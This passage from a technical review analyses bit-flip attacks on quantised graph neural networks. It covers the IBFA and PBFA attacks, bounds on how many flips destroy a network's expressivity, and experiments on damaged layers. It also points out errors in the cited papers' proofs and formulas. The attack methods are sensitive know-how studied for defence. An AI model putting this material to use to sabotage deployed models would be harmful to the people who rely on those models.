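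Flipping 13 bits chosen in this way cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million weight bits, from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, Rakin and colleagues needed 7 to 17 flips across five trials to reduce the accuracy of an int8 ResNet-20 from 92% to below 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

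The attacker needs no true labels, because Rakin and colleagues measure the loss against the clean network's outputs. The attack therefore pushes the network away from its original answers. This works well against an accurate model, but if the original answers were often wrong, moving away from them does not necessarily make the model worse.

### Reversing the objective

The Injectivity Bit Flip Attack (IBFA) keeps this search but changes what it optimises. PBFA looks for flips that drive the outputs away from a target. IBFA takes two batches of graphs, X_a and X_b, and looks for flips that make the damaged network's outputs on the two batches as similar as possible:

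minimise ℒ(Φ̂(X_a), Φ̂(X_b))

Φ̂ is the network with the flipped bits, and ℒ measures the difference between two sets of outputs. The two objectives can select different flips. Suppose a clean network assigns a toxic molecule G a 0.9 probability of being toxic and a harmless molecule H a 0.1 probability, and the attacker can choose among three flips. The loss in the table is the average cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

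| Flip | Output for G | Output for H | Classification loss | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 |

PBFA selects flip A, which makes every answer wrong. The network still tells the two molecules apart as well as before, so anyone who noticed the inversion could repair it by swapping the labels. IBFA selects B or C, which make the outputs for the two molecules equal, so swapping the labels would not help. Its objective gives no preference between B and C, and it does not depend on why the outputs are equal. The cause could be a broken aggregation step or an output layer that returns 0.9 for every input.

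The attack's result depends on which two batches it uses. If X_a and X_b contain different graphs of the same classes in the same order, the clean network already gives them similar outputs, leaving the search little difference to reduce. Kummer and colleagues therefore select the pair of batches on which the clean network's outputs differ most, measured by the same ℒ. They don't compare the graphs directly, but assume that graphs with very different outputs also have very different structures.

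In the IBFA1 variant, the attacker selects the two batches once and reuses them in every round. After a few flips, however, the network may no longer distinguish the chosen batches, though it still distinguishes others, so IBFA2 repeats the selection on the damaged network before each round. This takes Θ(kn²) time for k rounds and n samples, so the work grows in proportion to k and to the square of n. A pool of 10,000 samples contains about 50 million pairs, so ten rounds require about 500 million comparisons, while a pool of 100 samples contains only 4,950 pairs per round. The network processes each sample only once per round, so the quadratic growth comes from comparing outputs, which IBFA1 does only for its single selection.

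### L1 loss and KL divergence

When the task is a single yes-or-no question, the network returns one probability per graph. Kummer and colleagues then use the L1 loss, which is the average absolute difference between the paired outputs. They chose L1 for simplicity, though they could have used other norms.

With several classes or several questions, the network returns a row of probabilities for each graph. L1 averages over the whole row, which, according to the paper, hides differences in individual probabilities. The attack therefore replaces L1 with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all classes. KL divergence weighs a difference by its relative size. The absolute differences between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) add up to 0.2, as do those between (0.89, 0.11) and (0.99, 0.01). But the KL divergence is 0.020 for the first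 pair and 0.169 for the second, about eight times as large, because the second probability falls to an eleventh of its value.

This reasoning fits tasks with several exclusive classes, whose probabilities sum to one. It applies less well to the molecular datasets with many separate yes-or-no questions, since the answers to twelve toxicity tests do not form one distribution. The better argument for those four datasets is empirical, because neither variant of IBFA still outperformed PBFA when Kummer and colleagues used L1 on them.

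Both measures are zero exactly when the outputs agree, so an attacker with unlimited time would aim for the same result with either. The difference in how well they work shows how much a greedy search of a few dozen flips depends on the measure used to choose each flip.

### What the attacker has to know

In the setting that Kummer and colleagues call gray-box, the attacker has some knowledge of the training data and the model's general structure. The attacker can also flip exactly the bits that the search selects, an assumption about hardware that a later section examines. The attacker does not need labels, nor does the original PBFA require them.

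Computing the gradients, however, requires the weights. The paper names several ways to get them: the target may be a publicly available pre-trained model, the attacker may own an identical device, or side channels such as a processor's cache behaviour may leak the parameters. Kummer's 2025 thesis still calls the setting gray-box in its summary of the attack, but says that the attacker knows the parameters. Its chapter on limitations calls the same setting white-box, the usual term for complete access, which is more accurate, at least for the weights. Kummer concedes there that the setting is a best case for the attacker and "arguably overstates" what real adversaries can do, but defends it as necessary for a first attack meant to find out how vulnerable the networks are.

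Other papers relax the assumption in different ways. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2025) assumes an attacker with physical access to the chip who does not know the model but infers from memory traffic which layer is running. This attacker still has access to the gradients and the test data. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attacks on quantised networks in general when the weights are unknown.

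### Which tasks should be vulnerable

If IBFA works by destroying a network's ability to distinguish structures, it should do the most harm on tasks that depend on that ability. To make this precise, Kummer and colleagues first define an ideal task in which the network must give two graphs the same output exactly when the WL test gives them the same multiset of colours after k rounds. They then relax this definition using a measure of how much two multisets overlap, because real labels never match WL colours perfectly.

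The measure is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of two sums over all colours. The numerator adds up the smaller of each colour's counts in the two multisets, and the denominator adds up the larger. The distance is 0 for equal multisets and 1 for multisets with no common element.

After one round, the five-node path and the triangle with a separate edge from the first section both have two nodes of colour 2 and three of colour 3, so their distance is 0. After two rounds, the path has {{4, 4, 5, 5, 6}} and the other graph has {{6, 6, 6, 7, 7}}. Across all colours, the smaller counts add up to 1 and the larger ones to 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the distance is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. More rounds never reduce the distance, because they split colours without merging any.

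The relaxed task is called the ε-GLWL discrimination task, where GL stands for graph level and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the average Jaccard distance over all pairs of graphs in a class is at most ε, the network must give all graphs in that class the same output. Otherwise, it must give each of them a different output.

For example, suppose one class contains the four-node path and the triangle with an attached node. After one round, a node's colour corresponds to its degree, so the multisets are {{1, 1, 2, 2}} and {{1, 2, 2, 3}}, and their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Suppose a second class contains the star and the square, whose multisets {{1, 1, 1, 3}} and {{2, 2, 2, 2}} have distance 1. With ε = 0.5, the network has to merge the two graphs in the first class but separate the two in the second, even though the second pair also shares a label.

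Taken literally, the definition sets no condition on graphs from different classes, which are the ones a classifier has to separate. If every class had an average below ε, a network that gave all graphs the same output would satisfy it. The accompanying text makes the stronger claim that any ε below 1 still forces the network to distinguish certain substructures. The definition makes better sense as a description of how structurally similar the graphs within each class of a dataset are.

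Kummer and colleagues drew 3,200 graphs from each dataset and computed the average distances within each class for one to seven rounds. The molecular datasets had smaller distances than the two social ones, and a suitable ε separates the two groups for each number of rounds. They take this as a sign that class and structure are more closely linked in molecules. But molecules consist of a few kinds of atoms with a few bonds each, so molecules from different classes may resemble each other just as much. To show a link between class and structure, one would have to compare distances within classes with distances between them.

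### Results on eight datasets

In the main experiments, Kummer and colleagues attacked a five-layer GIN with int8 weights and a virtual node, an extra node connected to all others that passes information across the whole graph. They trained each network for 30 epochs and quantised it during training so the weights could adapt to the rounding. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | Graphs | What the network predicts | Metric | Outcome |
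|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molpcba | 437,929 | 128 biological activities | Average precision | IBFA stronger |
| ogbg-molmuv | 93,087 | 17 drug-screening targets | Average precision | IBFA stronger, PBFA had little effect |
| ogbg-molhiv | 41,127 | HIV inhibition | AUROC | IBFA stronger, PBFA had little effect |
| ogbg-moltoxcast | 8,576 | 617 toxicity-related properties | AUROC | IBFA stronger, PBFA had no apparent effect |
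| ogbg-moltox21 | 7,831 | 12 toxicity measurements | AUROC | IBFA stronger, PBFA had little effect |
| ogbg-molbace | 1,513 | Inhibition of an enzyme | AUROC | IBFA2 slightly weaker than PBFA |
| GITHUB_STARGAZERS | 12,725 | Users' interest in machine learning or web development | Accuracy | Equal |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | A scientist's field, out of three | Accuracy | IBFA1 slightly weaker than PBFA |

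IBFA pushed the networks to random or nearly random output with fewer than 33 flips on average, within the 24 to 50 flips considered achievable in earlier work. Random flips in these numbers had little effect. On ogbg-molbace, PBFA needed 33% more flips than IBFA1 for a comparable result.

Each experiment started with five rounds per attack, and rounds were added until one attack reached near-random output. The other attacks then received the same number of rounds. The numbers of flips still differ somewhat, because the search tries combinations of bits when no single flip helps, so one round can flip several. This protocol shows which attack reaches near-random output first, but not how many more flips the others would need. Only the case study indicates that gap. In it, PBFA eventually reached random output on ogbg-molhiv with about thirty times the 33 flips.

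Repeating the input selection, as IBFA2 does, added little damage. IBFA2 did slightly more damage than IBFA1 on ogbg-molhiv, COLLAB and GITHUB_STARGAZERS, and the same or less on the other five datasets. Both variants did better with selected inputs than with randomly chosen batches. An attacker who has obtained the weights needs very little data to select from. When limited to a random 1% of the training data, which is at most 15 molecules for ogbg-molbace, both variants remained highly destructive, and usually more so than PBFA.

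The results across datasets mostly fit the prediction. IBFA had its clearest advantage on molecules and very little or none on the two social datasets. But the two attacks were also close on ogbg-molbace, which is molecular, and two social datasets are too few to show what sets them apart. They differ from the molecular datasets in graph size as well as in the link between class and structure. Their graphs are several times larger, and COLLAB's have thousands of edges on average.

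The preprint uses these eight datasets. The version that Kummer and colleagues published at the KDD conference in August 2024 adds four node-classification datasets, for a total of twelve. The summary in Kummer's thesis gives the total as ten, which matches neither version.

### Whether lost injectivity explains the damage

Part of the argument for injectivity is logically sound. If a GIN separates all graphs that the WL test separates, and bit flips then make its readout return the same vector for two of them, at least one layer, or the readout, is no longer injective on inputs that occur. Otherwise, the sufficiency theorem would guarantee different vectors. But the experiments measure prediction quality, which can collapse even when no two of these graphs receive the same vector.

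Suppose a damaged network gives two toxic molecules the scores 0.1 and 0.4 and two harmless ones the scores 0.2 and 0.3. The toxic molecule with 0.4 ranks above both harmless ones and the toxic molecule with 0.1 ranks below both, so the AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5, the same as for guessing, even though all four scores are different. A network that scored molecules by their number of atoms would also look random on many tasks, but it would separate every pair of molecules of different size. Only a direct count of the graphs that a damaged network still separates can show whether it has lost the ability to tell graphs apart. A later section reports such counts.

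IBFA aims at equal outputs, which makes collisions more plausible than they would be under PBFA. But equal outputs can also arise in the classifier behind the readout, which the theorem does not cover. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a single flip in an output layer changes a stored weight from 85 to −43 and misleads the network. In graph networks, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao lowered the accuracy of GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, by 17% on Cora with one flip in its last layer. Their search maximises the classification loss, so the result shows that a graph network can lose much of its accuracy to an attack that does not target injectivity. It does not show that an int8 network would fail as easily, because their networks store 32-bit floating-point weights, in which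 one flip can do far more than in int8.

The locations of the flips are the best evidence for the injectivity account. On three molecular datasets, PBFA usually confined its flips to two of the five layers, most often those near the input. IBFA spread its flips over at least four layers, which would be necessary if later layers can repair a merge. Most were in the MLPs that follow the neighbourhood sums, with fewer in the linear output layer. If IBFA only disrupted the classifier, one would expect the flips to concentrate in the output layer. The MLPs contain nearly all the weights, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because PBFA's flips were distributed differently in networks of the same design.

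However, the objective can explain the spread of flips across layers almost as easily without any collisions. Many layers contribute to the difference between the outputs on two batches, so a greedy search that has used up the best flips in one layer will find the next best in another. Each flip only has to shrink that difference, and one that reduces it from 0.3 to 0.01 is very successful even though every graph keeps its own output. Flips in the MLPs can also overwhelm the classifier with large values while the graph vectors remain distinct. The choice of layers therefore makes a jammed output layer unlikely as the main cause, but it does not show whether the graph vectors have merged or have merely become useless to the classifier.

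In the preprint, Kummer and colleagues also repeated the attack on five-layer GCNs, which they describe as averaging each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Averaging is not injective even in an intact network, yet IBFA still did at least as much damage as PBFA on the molecular datasets they tried. This is, as they say, a first sign that the attack works beyond GIN, but it also means that IBFA's advantage does not depend on breaking an injective aggregation. The result is compatible with the weaker claim that IBFA reduces whatever ability a network has to tell graphs apart, since a GCN still separates many graphs and can lose that ability.

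There is also a simpler explanation for PBFA's poor results. Kummer and colleagues suggest that PBFA suffers when the clean model's predictions, which it uses as targets, are poor. The published version of the paper adds two datasets with low homophily (Texas and Wisconsin), meaning that connected nodes often have different labels, and two with high homophily (Cora and PubMed). On Texas and Wisconsin, IBFA did heavy damage and PBFA was hardly better than random flips. On Cora and PubMed, IBFA1 remained effective, but PBFA did clearly more harm than random flips, especially on Cora. Poor targets would also explain the result on ogbg-moltoxcast, where the clean model was barely better than chance and PBFA achieved nothing in 2,662 flips. They explain the result on ogbg-molhiv less well, because the clean model's AUROC there was 0.71. An attacker who had the true labels could use those as PBFA's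 targets instead. If PBFA then did as much damage as IBFA, the gap between the two attacks would no longer be evidence about expressivity.

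## How many bit flips are enough: the 2025 bounds

IBFA finds its flips by searching, so its flip counts hold only for the networks under attack. A general bound has to be derived from the shape of a layer and the inputs it receives. Kummer and colleagues published such bounds in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. They ask how many flips are always enough to stop a network that matches the WL test on a dataset from separating at least one pair of nodes or graphs that the test separates.

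### Neural moments

Suppose a function f encodes each element of a multiset as a vector. The moment of f is the sum of these encodings:

f̂({{x₁, …, x_k}}) = f(x₁) + … + f(x_k)

If f is a neural network, the sum of f over the elements of a multiset is called a neural moment, and f is moment injective if different multisets always have different sums. In a GIN, each layer after the first adds up vectors produced by the previous layer's MLP, so that MLP acts as f.

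*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* shows that whether a network with layers of the form f(x) = σ(Ax + b) can be moment injective depends on its activation function σ. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are analytic, meaning that a power series gives their values around every point, but are not polynomials. With these, almost every choice of the weights A and b makes the layer moment injective. For two different multisets, the difference between their moments is an analytic function of the weights, and it is not zero everywhere because some weights separate them. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so random real weights separate the pair with probability one.

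If the elements come from a countable set, such as the chemical elements, there are only countably many pairs of multisets, so the exceptional weights for all pairs together still have volume zero and a single output is enough. For multisets of up to n arbitrary real vectors with p entries each, 2np + 1 outputs are enough, and any continuous f needs at least np. For up to four vectors with three entries each, 25 outputs are enough and any continuous f needs at least 12.

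Polynomials fail because they depend on too few properties of a multiset. The multisets {{1, 5, 6}} and {{2, 3, 7}} have the same size, the same sum (12) and the same sum of squares (62). If σ squares its input, each output is a sum of terms a²x² + 2abx + b², so the two multisets produce the same output for any a and b.

Piecewise linear functions such as ReLU networks fail because they have straight pieces. On a straight piece, f(x − ε) + f(x + ε) = 2f(x), so {{x − ε, x + ε}} collides with {{x, x}}. Adding neurons shortens the pieces but never removes them. Restricting the elements to whole numbers does not help, because the last piece extends to infinity. It therefore contains N, 2N and 3N for a large enough N, and {{N, 3N}} collides with {{2N, 2N}}.

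A ReLU network can still be moment injective if only finitely many elements can occur. For the elements 1, 2 and 3, the three outputs ReLU(x − 0.5), ReLU(x − 1.5) and ReLU(x − 2.5) are enough. Summing these outputs over the multiset {{1, 3}} gives the moment (3, 1.5, 0.5), while {{2, 2}} gives (3, 1, 0). Only 3s contribute to the last sum, so it determines how many 3s there are. The middle sum then determines the number of 2s, and the first determines the number of 1s. A finite dataset produces only finitely many vectors, so ReLU networks can match the WL test on it.

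The result for analytic functions guarantees nothing about int8 weights, because the finitely many matrices that int8 can store form a set of volume zero. Nodes with different colours can also have nearly identical vectors. In the paper's check on 600 graphs, these vectors were typically about 0.1 apart, but the closest were about 10⁻⁷ apart. Smooth functions inevitably produce small gaps, because replacing {{x, x}} with {{x − ε, x + ε}} changes the moment only in proportion to ε².

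Kummer reads these results as a sign that random flips rarely harm expressivity, and therefore studies flips that an attacker chooses.

### The error in Proposition 1

Kummer and colleagues first give a condition meant to guarantee moment injectivity for any f. It uses linear independence, which holds for a set of vectors if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In Proposition 1, they conclude that f is moment injective on multisets of at most n elements, with n at least 2, if it always maps the distinct elements of such a multiset to linearly independent vectors.

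As printed, this is false. Let n be 2, and let f map four elements to (1, 0), (0, 1), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). None of these vectors is a multiple of another, so any two are independent and the condition holds. Yet

(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2/3, 1/3) + (1/3, 2/3) = (1, 1),

so two different multisets collide. The same thing happens for n = 3 with f(t) = (1, t, t²). Any three different numbers have independent images, but {{1, 5, 6}} and {{2, 3, 7}} both have the moment (3, 12, 62).

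The proof supposes that two different multisets A and B have equal moments. Subtracting one moment from the other gives a sum that equals zero, in which each encoding f(x) is multiplied by the difference between the counts of x in A and in B. Up to 2n different elements can appear in this sum. The proof then asserts that two of the terms must cancel each other, which would contradict the independence of that pair. In the first counterexample, however, the four terms sum to zero without any two of them cancelling.

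The proposition holds if we require any 2n images to be independent. The sum can then be zero only if every multiplier is zero, which means that A and B contain each element equally often. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* proves this version for functions of a single real number. The new condition is stricter than the original, since 2n independent vectors need at least 2n outputs. If fewer than 2n elements can occur, it is enough that all their images are independent. One-hot labels meet this requirement. Each label is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so the sum counts how often each label occurs.

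The conference paper as reprinted in Kummer's thesis has the same proposition and the same faulty step. But the later argument needs only the converse, that f cannot be moment injective if it maps two elements x and y to the same value. This holds because {{x}} and {{y}} then have the same moment.

The paper's second and more important slip is in Lemma 1, which attributes to Xu and colleagues the claim that a network matches the WL test if all its MLPs are injective and each layer distinguishes a node's own vector from its neighbours' vectors. This omits the sufficiency theorem's requirement that the aggregation also be injective. For example, suppose every MLP in a GIN returns its input unchanged, and so is injective. On unlabelled graphs, a node with d neighbours then has the value 1 + ε + d after layer 1. In layer 2, a node whose two neighbours have degrees 1 and 3 receives the same sum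 as a node whose two neighbours both have degree 2, such as the middle of the five-node path. The network therefore gives both nodes the same value, although the WL test separates them in round 2.

Both errors are harmless if one directly assumes that the network matches the WL test before the attack. The bounds are on the number of bit flips that make one weight matrix map two inputs to the same output, and counting those flips does not use Proposition 1 or Lemma 1.

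### When a layer keeps two inputs apart

Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies the activation function to every output. Each row of W holds the weights for one output. Before activation, that output is the dot product of the row and the input, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Lemma 2 covers injective activation functions such as the sigmoid. With these, the layer separates all the inputs it receives exactly when, for every pair of different inputs, at least one row gives two different dot products. The row can vary from pair to pair. This holds because applying an injective function to each output neither creates nor removes a difference.

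Under ReLU, two inputs with different dot products can still produce the same output. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent one carbon neighbour and one nitrogen neighbour, and a row has the weights −1 and −2. The dot products are then −1 and −2. The sigmoid turns them into 0.27 and 0.12, but ReLU turns both into 0. Lemma 3 therefore also requires the separating row to give a positive dot product for at least one of the two inputs. One is enough because ReLU leaves the positive value unchanged and returns a different value for the other input.

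An analytic function is not necessarily injective. SiLU, z · sigmoid(z), is analytic and not a polynomial, so the result on neural moments applies to it. But it takes the value −0.269 at both z = −1 and z ≈ −1.6, so it is not injective and Lemma 2 does not apply.

### The bound for two nodes

To merge two nodes in a layer, an attacker has to make every row of the weight matrix give the same dot product for both of their inputs. The attacker can always do this by zeroing the weights at the d positions where the inputs differ, in each of the m rows. Each dot product then depends only on positions where the inputs agree. The attack changes d · m weights of b bits each, so it takes at most d · m · b flips.

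In Theorem 1, d comes from the two inputs in the dataset that differ in the most positions, so the bound covers every pair. The theorem states that O(d · m · b) flips can compromise the network's ability to separate nodes. The O notation allows a constant factor, but the proof gives d · m · b itself.

The following matrix has two rows of int8 weights. The inputs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) differ in the second and third positions.

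| Row | Dot products before | Row after zeroing | Dot products after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (37, 5, 12) | 47 and 49 | (37, 0, 0) | 37 and 37 | 4 |
| (−20, 64, 3) | 108 and −17 | (−20, 0, 0) | −20 and −20 | 3 |

The formula allows 2 · 2 · 8 = 32 flips, but seven are enough. Zeroing a weight requires flipping only its 1 bits, and 5, 12, 64 and 3 have seven of these in total. Changing the 12 to 10 instead of zero takes two flips and gives the first row the value 47 for both inputs, which lowers the total to five.

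Choosing the most different pair makes the bound even looser. Merging any one pair that the WL test separates is enough to break the match with the test, so an attacker would look for a pair that takes few flips to merge. For example, if two nodes differ only in how many carbon neighbours they have, their inputs to the first layer differ in one position, and m · b flips suffice.

A single flip is enough in special cases, as Kummer and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (0, 5) and (64, 3), and the layer receives the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0). The first row gives 0 for both inputs, so only the second row separates them, giving 64 and 128. Flipping the only 1 in the binary form of 64 (01000000) turns that weight into 0, and the layer then gives the same output for both inputs.

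The same example contradicts a formula in the paper's appendix, intended as an upper bound on the probability that a random flip harms expressivity. For separating nodes, the bound is the number of weights in the last layer raised to the power −(d · m · 2^b). If the two-row matrix is that last layer, it has four weights stored in 32 bits in total. Flipping one of these bits merges the two inputs, so a random flip succeeds with probability 1/32, but the formula's upper bound is 4^(−512). The formula is wrong because it is derived from a number of flips that is always sufficient, and far fewer may be enough.

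### The bound for two graphs

Merging two graphs means making their multisets of node vectors equal. Kummer and colleagues consider only graphs with the same number of nodes, since multisets of different sizes can't be equal. They measure the distance between two graphs by the WL difference e, which is the number of colours left over after matching equal colours in the two multisets one to one. After two rounds, the five-node path has the colours {{4, 4, 5, 5, 6}} and the triangle with a separate edge has {{6, 6, 6, 7, 7}}. The 6 in the first multiset matches one 6 in the second, which leaves eight colours unmatched, so e = 8.

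The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the two graphs of equal size in the dataset with the greatest WL difference. Merging one pair of nodes requires at most d · m · b flips, and repeating this for all e leftover nodes gives a bound of O(e · d · m · b).

This count is higher than necessary. The leftover nodes are divided equally between the two graphs, so e/2 pairs are enough, or four in the example. More importantly, the flips needed for each pair should not be added together, because a weight set to zero for one pair is zero for every pair. An attacker can merge all nodes at once by zeroing the whole matrix, which takes at most as many flips as the matrix has bits. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs in int8 has 8,192 bits. With e = 8 and d = 32, Theorem 2 gives a bound of 65,536 flips, eight times the number of bits in the layer. The bound should therefore cap e · d at the number of input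 positions.

Both theorems also apply to other architectures because the argument concerns a single weight matrix. The paper extends them to GCNs by treating each layer's transformation as a one-layer MLP, and also to GATs, apart from the refinements for the first layer and for homophily.

### Why ReLU removes the factor b

Under ReLU, an attacker can give two inputs the same output by making their dot products with the weights negative, without setting any weight to zero. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, making the relevant weights negative is enough, and this takes at most one flip per weight because each weight has only one sign bit. Kummer and colleagues conclude that the bound for nodes falls from O(d · m · b) to O(d · m), and the bound for graphs from O(e · d · m · b) to O(e · d · m).

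The reduction is right in substance, but d is the wrong count. Changing signs only where the inputs differ may leave the dot products positive. Take the row (100, 4) and the inputs (3, 1) and (3, 2), which differ in the second position. Flipping the top bit of the 4 turns it into −124, and the dot products become 176 and 52, so ReLU still separates the inputs. The attacker also has to flip the top bit of the 100, which turns it into −28. This makes the dot products −208 and −332, and ReLU returns 0 for both. The number of flips that is always enough is m times the number of positions where at least one input is nonzero. If the layer has positive bias terms, the attacker may need up to m more flips to make those negative too.

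The requirement that inputs be non-negative is often met, because label counts and sums of ReLU outputs are never negative. But an MLP that ends without a ReLU can pass negative numbers to the next layer, where negative weights no longer guarantee negative dot products.

Flipping every sign bit in a floating-point weight matrix negates each dot product. If the activation function is injective, such as a sigmoid, the layer still separates the same inputs, because different numbers have different negatives. Under ReLU, making the whole matrix negative causes the layer to return zero for every node, rather than merging just one pair. Later layers have a harder time repairing this than a nonzero constant.

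### The first layer

If the features are one-hot labels, the first layer's bound can be calculated from the maximum degree or the number of labels. Each node's input counts the labels around it, so a node with few neighbours has few nonzero counts. Corollary 1 puts the number of positions that matter for two nodes at twice the maximum degree or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. Multiplying this number by m and b gives the bound.

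Suppose the nodes are atoms of seven types, no atom has more than four neighbours, and the first weight matrix has 32 outputs and 8-bit weights. Twice the maximum degree is 8, but there are only seven labels, so seven positions count. The bound is 32 · 8 · 7 = 1,792 flips. Under ReLU, it is 32 · 7 = 224 sign-bit flips. The table compares this case with two others that have the same number of outputs and bits per weight.

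| Labels | Maximum degree | Positions | Flips that suffice | Sign bits under ReLU | Bits in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 1,792 | 224 | 1,792 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 128 | 1,792 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 | 256 | 10,240 |

In the first case, the general bound is the number of bits in the matrix, so it shows only that a layer with no weights left cannot separate anything. The bound of 224 sign bits is more informative, but the attacker may need fewer flips because they can skip weights that are already negative. If half of the weights are negative, 112 flips are enough.

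The corollary does not account for a node's own label, which the networks in the paper add to those of its neighbours. A node of degree 4 can therefore have five different labels in its sum, and two such nodes can have ten between them. The limit in the first case is still seven labels, but the number of positions rises from 4 to 6 in the second case and from 8 to 10 in the third.

### The refinement for homophily

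If connected nodes usually have the same label, a node with four neighbours will often see only one or two different labels. Its input then has fewer nonzero entries, and merging it with another node should take fewer flips. Corollary 2 expresses this by replacing twice the maximum degree with

2 · (maximum degree) · (1 − H_D) · (1 − P_D).

H_D is the average homophily ratio, the share of a graph's edges that join nodes with the same label. The labels here are input features such as atom types, whereas for Cora and Texas in the previous section they were the classes to predict. P_D is meant to be the probability that two randomly chosen nodes are connected.

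The printed formula for P_D divides each graph's number of edges by its number of node pairs, then adds up the results for all graphs without dividing by the number of graphs. MUTAG's 188 molecules have 17.9 nodes and 19.8 edges on average, so a typical molecule has about 151 node pairs and adds about 0.13 to the sum. This gives a P_D of roughly 25, which cannot be a probability and makes both 1 − P_D and the number of flips negative.

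Dividing by the number of graphs gives about 0.13, the probability that two nodes from the same molecule are connected. But the paper's wording refers to two nodes drawn from all graphs together. Most such pairs come from different molecules and can't be connected, so the probability is only about 0.0007 and the factor 1 − P_D has almost no effect. With H_D = 0.5 and P_D = 0.13, the seven-label example has 2 · 4 · 0.5 · 0.87 = 3.48 positions, which corresponds to about 891 flips, or 111 sign bits under ReLU.

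Even with P_D corrected, Corollary 2 is an estimate, not an upper bound, because it combines a maximum with averages. If every atom in a dataset is carbon, for example, H_D is 1 and the formula gives zero as the required number of flips. But the first layer still receives different inputs for atoms with one neighbour and atoms with two, and an intact network separates them. The corollary is more useful as a prediction that attacks on the first layer need fewer bit flips when homophily is higher.

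### From the bounds to actual attacks

Kummer describes the results as upper bounds on the number of malicious flips that a network's expressivity can resist. Fewer flips may still be enough to reduce expressivity. A guarantee would need a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker requires, and the single-flip case shows that no lower bound above one holds for all networks.

For the same reason, a higher upper bound does not make a network safer. Kummer and colleagues suggest using features with more dimensions, or replacing one-hot labels with dense vectors that remain linearly independent. Dense vectors differ in more positions, so d rises and zeroing every relevant weight takes more flips. But this does not affect an attacker who finds a way to equalise the dot products with fewer flips. The same paper also reports experiments on whether such changes help in practice.

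Later layers may also undo a collision that the bounds count, so the graph-level bound guarantees a loss of expressivity only if the attack hits the last layer and the readout uses that layer alone. Kummer and colleagues nevertheless write that any performance drop from lost expressivity occurs with fewer flips than their worst-case estimates. This is plausible if the attacker chooses the flips well, but even a much larger number of random flips can miss the few weights that matter.

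IBFA needed fewer than 33 flips on average, far below 224 or 1,792. This is consistent with the bounds, which give a number of flips that always suffices for a simple method. A search over individual bits can find a way that needs fewer. IBFA's goal is also easier, because it only has to bring the network's final outputs close together, while the theorems require exact equality in all outputs of a layer.

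In the seven-label example, an attacker can set one of the 32 ReLU outputs to zero for every node by flipping at most seven sign bits, so 28 flips are enough for four outputs. If the rest of the network relies mainly on those four, its predictions may become useless. The remaining outputs can still separate every pair of nodes, and if they do, the layer has lost none of its expressivity. A few dozen flips can therefore ruin the network's predictions without causing any of the collisions that the bounds describe.

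## Experiments that count the graphs a damaged network can no longer separate

One can test whether bit flips merge graphs or only spoil predictions by counting the graphs that a damaged network still separates. Kummer and colleagues did this in the 2025 paper that contains the bounds, using ten graph collections from TUDataset, a public repository. Five are of chemical compounds, two of proteins, two of images divided into patches, and one of collaborations between film actors. The collections range in size from 188 to 4,110 graphs.

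All the networks had three layers and random 32-bit floating-point weights, and each used ReLU, sigmoid or SiLU activations. Besides GIN and GCN, the experiment included DS, a sum-based network that is named after the Deep Sets architecture and amounts to a GIN with ε = 0. Kummer and colleagues did not train the networks, because random weights almost always make them fully expressive and the bounds are supposed to hold for any weights.

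In each run they damaged one layer by flipping between 1% and 95% of its sign bits, exponent bits or mantissa bits (the digits M of the stored number). They chose the positions at random, but flipped sign bits only from 0 to 1, which makes positive weights negative, and the other bits only from 1 to 0, which makes weights smaller. Kummer explains in the thesis that completely random weights would nearly always leave the network expressive. The starting weights are spread evenly around zero, so flipping signs in both directions would produce another random network of the same kind.

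The restriction also excludes the crude attack that turns 0.37 into 10^38, because that requires changing a 0 to a 1 in the exponent. The exponent field of 0.37 is 125, or 01111101. Flipping the bit worth 64 lowers it to 61 and shrinks the weight to about 2 × 10^(−20). Mantissa flips shrink the weight far less, because they cannot bring 0.37 below 0.25.

The experiments covered 4,050 settings. Each setting used five random networks, and each network was the starting point for five separate rounds of damage, giving 25 runs per setting and 101,250 in total.

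### Three measures

The main measure, expressivity, is the share of non-isomorphic graphs whose last-layer sum differs from that of every other graph in the dataset. For the six connected four-node graphs from the second section, the damaged first layer min(z, 3) gave the totals 10, 9, 11, 12, 12 and 12. Three of the six graphs have a unique total, so expressivity after that layer is 50%. After layer 2, all six totals differ, so expressivity is 100%. The experiment measures only the last layer, so it ignores information from earlier layers that a readout joining all layers could still use.

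The unique mapping ratio, a proxy for injectivity, is the number of distinct outputs of a layer's MLP divided by the number of distinct inputs the MLP receives on the dataset. In the same example, the first MLP receives 2, 3 and 4 but returns only 2 and 3, so its ratio is 2/3. The second MLP returns its inputs unchanged, so its ratio is 1. The network's score is the product of the two ratios, 2/3, even though the network separates all six graphs.

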